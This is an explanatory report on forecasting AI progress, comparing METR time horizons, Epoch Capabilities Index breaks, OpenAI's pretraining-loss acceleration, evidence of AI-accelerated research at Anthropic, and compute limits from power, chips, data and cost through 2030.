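METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. It found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did poorly on them. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

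Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR time horizons and time horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google, using data the companies had published on their own AI use. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their METR time horizons from their ECI scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Time horizons on the *AI 2027* curve were more than 110 times as long as either company's, and about three times as long as the ECI-based estimates.

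The same method gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes of real work for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Critics replied that the ECI might be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some of the real tasks might be impossible. The last objection could explain much of the 33- to 41-fold gap. If 15% of requests inside a company are impossible for any agent, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. On GPT-5's curve, that lowers the 80% time horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. If 19% of requests are impossible, it falls to about 40 seconds, a drop as large as the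 gap. A 50% time horizon would change far less.

A constant gap would not be a reason to damp the trend. If time horizons on real work were 33 times shorter than METR's but also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given length about 18 months later. Someone forecasting AI's effects on jobs would need to allow for that delay but would use the same slope.

Naam's second claim, that the gap was widening, matters more for extrapolation. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Impossible requests don't explain the slower growth, because a fixed share of them would shorten the time horizon by about the same factor each month. But employees may give harder work to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Four months of data from one company are also too little to establish a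 long-run growth rate.

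## Disputed breaks in general capability measures since 2024

METR's time horizons mostly describe software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, so it should be a better guide to general progress. Most analysts accept that the ECI started rising faster in 2024. They disagree about whether progress sped up again in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone extending only the latest trend has to decide when that trend began.

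### How the index works and what it forecast

The equation behind the ECI uses only the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change the expected scores, so the scale needs fixed points. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero and its steepness to one. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues also left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on different models being tested on the same benchmarks.

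A single capability score does not capture some specialisation. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predict, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Scores also change as new results are added. GPT-5.2's score rose by 1.3 points between two versions of the index, or about five weeks of progress at the recent rate.

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) on the study's original scale, or about 13 points a year on the published scale. Extending this trend in a straight line gave a score of about 4.4 units by October 2028, which would require three more jumps as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They converted that score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

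They searched for a break and found one in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the doubling they required to call a change an acceleration. Epoch AI later estimated a 90% acceleration in the same month, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Reasoning models are the usual explanation, but OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the April break. With so few record-setting models, the estimated date of the break could easily be off by that much.

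The 2026 models are a first test of these slopes. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June 2026, ten months after GPT-5. The table starts from GPT-5's 150 points and uses yearly damping parameters.

| Rule | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before April 2024 | 157.0 | 5.5 too low |
| Average slope, damped, φ = 0.5 | 158.1 | 4.4 too low |
| Average slope, damped, φ = 0.9 | 160.4 | 2.1 too low |
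| Average slope | 161.0 | 1.5 too low |
| Slope since April 2024, damped, φ = 0.9 | 163.0 | 0.6 too high |
| Slope since April 2024 | 163.7 | 1.3 too high |

The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which excludes only the two lowest forecasts. The ranking of the other forecasts depends on the date at which they are compared. No model had beaten the record by the start of August. For that date, the forecast from the average slope was within half a point of the record, while the forecast from the undamped slope since April 2024 was almost four points too high.

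### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison is the closest thing to a forecasting competition for AI series. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from individual questions on several mathematics tests, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark.

Three of the eight curves were made of straight lines. The first was a single line through all the data. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed both a jump and a new slope. The third was a line with at most one break, which an automatic search added only if it improved the fit enough. The other five curves all bent upwards, ranging from a line with a slowly growing slope to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

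For each measure, the researchers backtested every curve from a first cutoff, then added one observation at a time and repeated the test. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They calculated errors for the next model and at three, six, nine and twelve months, but chose the six-month error in advance as the main test.

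In a small sample, one curve can win by luck, so they reran the comparison leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data when they used daily values. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. They repeated everything on four versions of the data, including one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four.

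Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well, so the comparison could not establish the current rate of growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training for such conditions. But the WeirdML data began only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to reveal a break.

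Epoch AI warned that the acceleration might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to use. The three measures also overlap, because they cover many of the same models and the ECI includes mathematics tests. The analysis used only four series, compared with 100,000 in the M4 competition, and only 11 models set a record on the ECI between September 2024 and March 2026.

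None of the eight curves was damped. The researchers ruled out gradual slowing in advance, even for curves whose formulas would have allowed it, such as the quadratic, so a slowdown could appear only as a lower slope after a break. The study therefore gives good evidence that a forecaster in 2025 should have switched to the steeper line, but no evidence about whether to damp it afterwards.

Adding a damped curve would probably not have settled the matter at six months. At 14 points a year, a straight line adds 7.0 points to the ECI over six months, and a damped trend with φ = 0.9 a year adds 6.8. That difference is far too small to detect when the scores are uncertain by two or three points. The gap would grow to about six points over three years, but reasoning models have not existed for that long.

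In a later update, with data into August 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI describes the growth since September 2024 as linear, so there was one clear break among public models and no obvious second one.

### Did Anthropic speed up again?

Evidence for a second break comes mainly from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

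The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies.

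*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at the current pace, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

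Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If the two contribute equally to growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms contribute two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

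Better algorithms require researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra assumed algorithmic progress was two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months the multiplier on researchers' work would have to be higher, perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated it at about twelve, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

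On this calculation, growth will keep speeding up if each new model helps researchers more than the last. Cotra considered this the natural default, and noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if the multiplier stayed at ten, progress would gradually slow again as ideas became harder to find. The speed-up could therefore fade even if METR is right that AI caused it.

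The blogger nostalgebraist gave a different explanation in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. On this view, each company's progress sped up once. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and soon held most of the records. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and its models then began to set the records. If the same advance in reinforcement learning reached the two companies at different times, the second break is not evidence that AI assistance was the cause.

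The published ECI scores allow a rough check. The table compares standard models from each company and leaves out the more expensive "Pro" versions.

| Models compared | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 12.5 |
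| Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 17.7 |

These figures fit the proposed timing. OpenAI's standard models improved at almost the same rate before and after GPT-5, while Anthropic's sped up by a factor of about 1.4. The figures fit the proposed sizes less well, since OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 looks much larger than twofold, although GPT-4's score is very uncertain. Slopes between two models also depend on which models are chosen. OpenAI's Pro versions, for example, gained about 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026.

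Another difficulty is that nostalgebraist's explanation requires Anthropic to have started large-scale reinforcement learning well after it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That model already scored 7.5 points more than the best Claude model of four months earlier.

A one-off jump is also possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that scores jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. That is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper climb. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a 1.63-fold increase in slope also fitted well. The jump would not repeat, so a forecaster who attributed all of the change to the slope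 would extrapolate too steeply.

Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's central estimate and its guess about AI's share are right, this forecast was also too cautious.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of measurements that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The loss is

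loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

Lower loss is better, but loss cannot fall below the level set by the unpredictability of the text, so a straight-line decline must eventually end.

OpenAI reported pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to these losses and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate after the break between four and ten times the earlier one.

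The ratio is so large partly because the old trend was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3.

Measurement problems may also have affected the early figures. OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were, hiding some early progress. This could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text for the test.

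In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply those improvements and use computing power it had been unable to use for pretraining. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for larger training runs, each lasting perhaps three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations should have to beat this one.

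If there was a backlog, neither fitted slope would predict future progress well. The old slope would be too low because OpenAI was falling behind what was possible, and the new one would be too high because OpenAI was catching up. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate and a little over a quarter of the new one. Training compute went through a similar boom and lull after 2012, and the most accurate forecasts of it came from averaging over both phases.

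Anthropic's data offer some support for gw. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company without a backlog should show a weaker break. However, the two companies measured loss on different text, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

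### Why loss and capability disagree

Benchmark scores should have jumped if the fall in loss reflected a sevenfold acceleration in general ability, but they did not. METR sees no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues describe the MCI's method in their November update.

Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, for example to reason through a problem. Models can produce long answers on the ECI and MCI, so a model can gain on these indices with little change in loss. The balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that its notes get less review than its research reports.

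GPT-4o and o3 are a clear example from the earlier break. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on the ECI and other measures while hardly changing loss.

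The two series may therefore have broken at different times for different reasons. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's models learned to make better use of long answers, and the ECI rose faster while loss stayed flat. In 2026 pretraining improved. The ECI could have stayed on its existing trend if gains from reinforcement learning slowed at about the same time, but nobody has shown that they did. If they did, one source of progress would have replaced another, much like the succession of S-curves behind long trends in computing. Damping the ECI trend because one source was running out would then have been a mistake.

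### What would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Explanation | Capability indices | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI help for researchers keeps growing (Cotra) | Growth speeds up further | Probably keeps falling quickly |
| AI helps, but by a constant factor | Growth slows gradually | Fall slows gradually |
| Each company speeds up once (nostalgebraist) | New straight line, with no return to the old slope | No clear prediction |
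| Backlog of pretraining work (gw) | No clear prediction | Slows once the backlog is used up |
| Two partly separate abilities (METR's note) | Can keep rising while either improves | Can change without a matching change in the indices |

Of the five explanations, only the backlog explanation implies a fairly quick return towards a slower rate, and it concerns OpenAI's loss. None implies that the ECI will soon return to the rate of 6 points a year seen among models without reasoning.

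Another year of ECI scores would distinguish some of these possibilities. If scores keep rising at the current 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's 162.5, they would reach about 176 in June 2027. Growth 1.4 times as fast would give 182, and 1.9 times as fast would give 189. These forecasts differ enough to tell apart even if each score is uncertain by about three points. After six months, the first two would differ by less than three points.

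Finding the cause requires other data. Scores at a fixed answer length would show whether models had become better at using extra output or had just used more of it. Loss figures paired with each model's training compute would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. If OpenAI's break came from a backlog, a company that had kept improving its pretraining should show little or no break, so a curve from Google would be a useful comparison.

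The most useful thing to know about Anthropic would be when it scaled up reinforcement learning. If that happened in late 2025, nostalgebraist's explanation would become much more plausible. METR's staff had access to the company's data on reinforcement learning and training compute, so the figures probably exist. Researchers could test AI's contribution directly by giving some research teams the newest models and others only older ones, then comparing how quickly the teams improved the same system.

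Company policy could soon make the loss series harder to interpret. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers stop at agreed levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. If companies did this, loss would level off whether or not a backlog had run out. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that developers would then have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Capability scores could therefore keep rising while loss stayed flat.

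## Adjusting trends for power, chips, data and money

Straight-line, damped and breakpoint-aware forecasts use only the past values of a series. A forecaster who knows that grid connections take years, or that a developer has shelved a model, has to adjust the forecast by hand. Companies that forecast demand for their products do this routinely, so there is good evidence on when it helps.

### When adjustments by hand work

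*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could then change it. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely than raising it to improve accuracy.

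Fildes and Goodwin (2007) suggest why in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Planners look foolish if a large change goes wrong, so they usually have reliable information when they make one. Many small changes mainly showed that the planner was doing the job. Upward changes often reflected the optimism of sales and marketing staff, and at the three manufacturers more than a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction. Together, all the manufacturers' changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Making only the downward changes would have cut it by more than 20 points.

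At the fourth company, a retailer, raising forecasts increased the average error from 32% to 65%. But what its planners called forecasts were often estimates of how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand.

Later results are mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only slightly more than half of products. Large downward changes again did best. They found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. However, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the inputs to an inventory system raised profits by 4.92% on average.

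The most likely reason for the difference is what the person knows. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which people with no extra information saw patterns in noise and made forecasts worse. People who had reliable news of a specific event, such as a sales promotion, usually made them better.

An adjustment should therefore rest on specific information that the extrapolation lacks. The belief that exponential growth can't last forever isn't specific enough, because it gives no date or size for the slowdown. The finding that downward adjustments did well is less useful for AI. They did well because they were free of the sales staff's optimism, whereas many of the scored forecasts of AI benchmarks and time horizons were too low. The companies' forecasts were also made only a week or a month ahead.

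The same review notes that people who extend a trend by eye tend to damp it unprompted. Applying a damping parameter to an expert's forecast, rather than to a fitted line, may therefore damp the trend twice for the same uncertainty.

### Four limits on training compute in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to find specific limits for AI, and estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. The last column compares these estimates with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, the largest known run.

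| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40–4,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200–10,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120–400,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000–200,000 |
| All four together | about 2 × 10²⁹ | 400 |

**Power** was likely to be the first constraint. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs to reduce the power needed about 24-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's central estimates were that US data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030 and that the best-supplied company could use 8 GW for a single run.

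Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI had expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and it reports that the largest AI data centre already had about 1.1 GW by mid-2026. The estimate of how much power developers will need has become less certain. In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW.

**Chip production** depends mainly on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumed that output would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these would make the computing power sold grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. There are hints of further slowing, but Epoch AI finds them not statistically significant and says they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

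AI chip shipments have grown a lot since 2024, when analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in the whole year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

**Data** is the least certain limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, roughly 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply. Epoch AI left out model-generated text because the evidence on its value was mixed.

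Nobody has tested this limit, since Grok 4 used less than a hundredth of the compute at the low end of the range. Reinforcement learning has also made it less clear what would run out, because models can now learn from their own attempts at problems. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, still forecasts that natural text will run out around 2027–2029 and that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after that. It also says that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had.

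**Latency** limits training runs because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Extra chips can't shorten a batch below the time signals need to pass through the model's layers and between chips, so a nine-month run can fit only a limited number of batches. This limit allows larger runs than the others do, but a related problem starts at a smaller scale. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, an Epoch AI paper found that above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, current hardware would spend more time moving data than calculating. Larger runs would still be possible but would waste computing power.

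### Using the ceiling

Epoch AI's combined figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP matches what fourfold annual growth from the largest training run of 2024 would give, so it did not lower Epoch's own forecast. But it would lower a forecast of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, which would reach about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030. That is 16 times the combined figure and above the entire range for power. Growth from Grok 4 would have to average about threefold a year to end 2030 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

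Treating a ceiling as a forecast, however, would repeat the retailer's mistake. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the largest data centre of mid-2026, with about 700,000, could support a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Yet no known run had used more compute than Grok 4 by September. Unless developers have kept larger runs secret, their own choices, rather than any of the four limits, are keeping the record from rising.

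Companies are building the hardware for much larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under published plans, the record would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at a Meta site in January 2028. If it kept doubling every seven months, one site would have 20 million in 2029.

Money could run short before then. The largest data centre of mid-2026 cost about $35 billion. At the same price per unit of computing power, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $1 trillion. If computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, that cost would fall to around $350 billion by the end of 2029, nearly a third of what analysts expect all the hyperscalers to spend in 2030. The 2024 study left open whether anyone would pay this much. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again judged growth feasible to 2030,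 but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### A limit from 2022, checked

Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar attempt in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They calculated what the largest training run would cost at Google's cloud prices if compute followed OpenAI's old trend of doubling every 3.4 months. The cost would be over $450 million at the end of 2021. It would pass the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022, the $13 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026.

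Cheaper computing hardly changed these dates. If prices halved every two years, the trend's cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027. Chips would run out sooner. By December 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and a supply ten times larger would delay that point by only a year. When growth is this fast, even a large error in estimating a limit changes the date of reaching it by only months.

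Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They were right that it would break, and had good reason to suspect that it already had, because GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days (one is about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) when the trend implied 20,000. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in July 2025. Developers therefore reached the cost that the trend implied for the end of 2021 three and a half years late.

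But none of the limits that Lohn and Musser dated caused the break in the trend, since companies could still afford far more compute. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow and progress to depend more on better algorithms, but they gave no new growth rate. A forecaster who read their report in 2022 would therefore have known to drop the 3.4-month doubling, but would still have needed another trend to replace it. Compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

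### From compute to time horizons

A limit on compute affects capability forecasts only if capability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of the link. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve as researchers spend compute on experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate proportional to it. If the time horizon has also been growing steadily, the result is

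growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant and research compute covers both training and experiments. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

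The evidence for a constant c is limited to two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which larger models used more compute with the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, but the trend flattened slightly at the top. Allowing for that flattening lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The model also assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in research. If AI could speed up research without more compute, time horizons could keep growing even if compute growth slowed.

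The proportional rule already fits recent data less well. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, roughly threefold a year. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so under the rule research compute should also have been growing about tenfold. Epoch AI finds that total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and better chips add only about a third to that. The gap is large, although these totals include the cost of serving customers.

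Faster growth also shortens the delays. Suppose the time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and growth halves at the start of 2028.

| Doubling time before 2028 | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Delay to the working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| 7 months | January 2028 | May 2032 | 26 months |

At the current pace, models would pass the month milestone before the slowdown started. Whitfill and colleagues may be right about the effect of slower compute growth but wrong about when the delay would occur.

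### The reinforcement-learning slowdown

Early in 2026, some forecasters gave another specific reason to expect growth in time horizons to slow. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, even though growth in developers' compute had not sped up to match. The forecasters attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, whose compute could grow faster than total training compute only until it made up a large share of that total. They expected the doubling time to then return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, leaving time horizons about ten times longer than they would have been without the speed-up.

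This adjustment is well formed because it gives a cause, a date and a new growth rate. The data so far neither support it nor rule it out. If the doubling time had lengthened steadily from 3.5 to seven months over 2026, the five-hour horizon of November 2025 would have reached about 33 hours a year later. Without a slowdown it would have reached 54 hours. The estimate of about 40 hours lies between the two. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown, but it averages over recent models, so it would be slow to reflect a change. The ECI has also kept rising in a straight line. If gains from reinforcement learning did fade, faster progress in pretraining in 2026 may have offset the loss.

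### Deliberate slowing

Developers and governments can also slow a trend on purpose. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company released GPT-6.2 in November. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a one-month delay lowers the public record by about a sixth while it lasts but doesn't change the slope. It also doesn't affect the company's internal capabilities, so a forecast has to specify whether it covers only released models.

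Waiting periods could matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single wait that stopped all progress would delay the time-horizon trend by that long and divide later forecasts by 1.5 to 1.8. If each much stronger model took six months to develop and was followed by such a wait, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 5.4.

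These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The proposal is also not law, so a forecaster could assign a probability to the slower trend line and raise that probability if a legislature passes the rule. This is easier to justify than damping the whole trend in response to talk of a pause.

### A date or a damping parameter

A ceiling and a damping parameter can give the same forecast for a particular year. The table extends training compute from Grok 4 at fivefold a year in two ways. One stops at Epoch AI's combined limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, treated for simplicity as fixed, and the other damps growth with φ = 0.9 a year.

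| July | Straight line (FLOP) | Straight line with ceiling (FLOP) | Damped, φ = 0.9 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

The two adjusted forecasts nearly coincide in 2030, but only the ceiling can be checked along the way. It is based on gigawatts, chip shipments and prices, which analysts measure every few months. If utilities connect twice as much power as expected, the forecaster can raise the ceiling years before anyone uses the electricity. A general φ of 0.9 can be compared only with the series itself. In July 2028 the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, about the error in a typical estimate of training compute, so even then it would be hard to tell from the series whether φ had been right.

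Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to tie any reassessment to concrete, observable triggers. For the compute forecast, a trigger could be US data centres reaching 30 GW of AI capacity before 2030, or a year in which the largest site stops growing.

A forecast that assumes a limit can fail because engineers find a way round it. Lohn and Musser cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the training of models like GPT-3 across many more chips. The largest example they described used 4,480 chips. Two years later, Meta used 16,000 chips, each more powerful, to train Llama 3.1. Energy modellers made the same mistake when they assumed that solar panel prices could not fall below a set minimum. Epoch AI's power limit could also prove too low, because it assumes that supply grows no faster than utilities and analysts forecast. Gas and solar plants take less than two years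 to build, and a developer that generates its own electricity can avoid the queue for a grid connection, which averages five years.

Forecasters should therefore estimate how likely a ceiling is to hold, as well as when the trend will reach it. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that developers will get around the power limit by 2030, the median forecast stops at the ceiling, but the upper part of the range should follow the straight-line trend past it.
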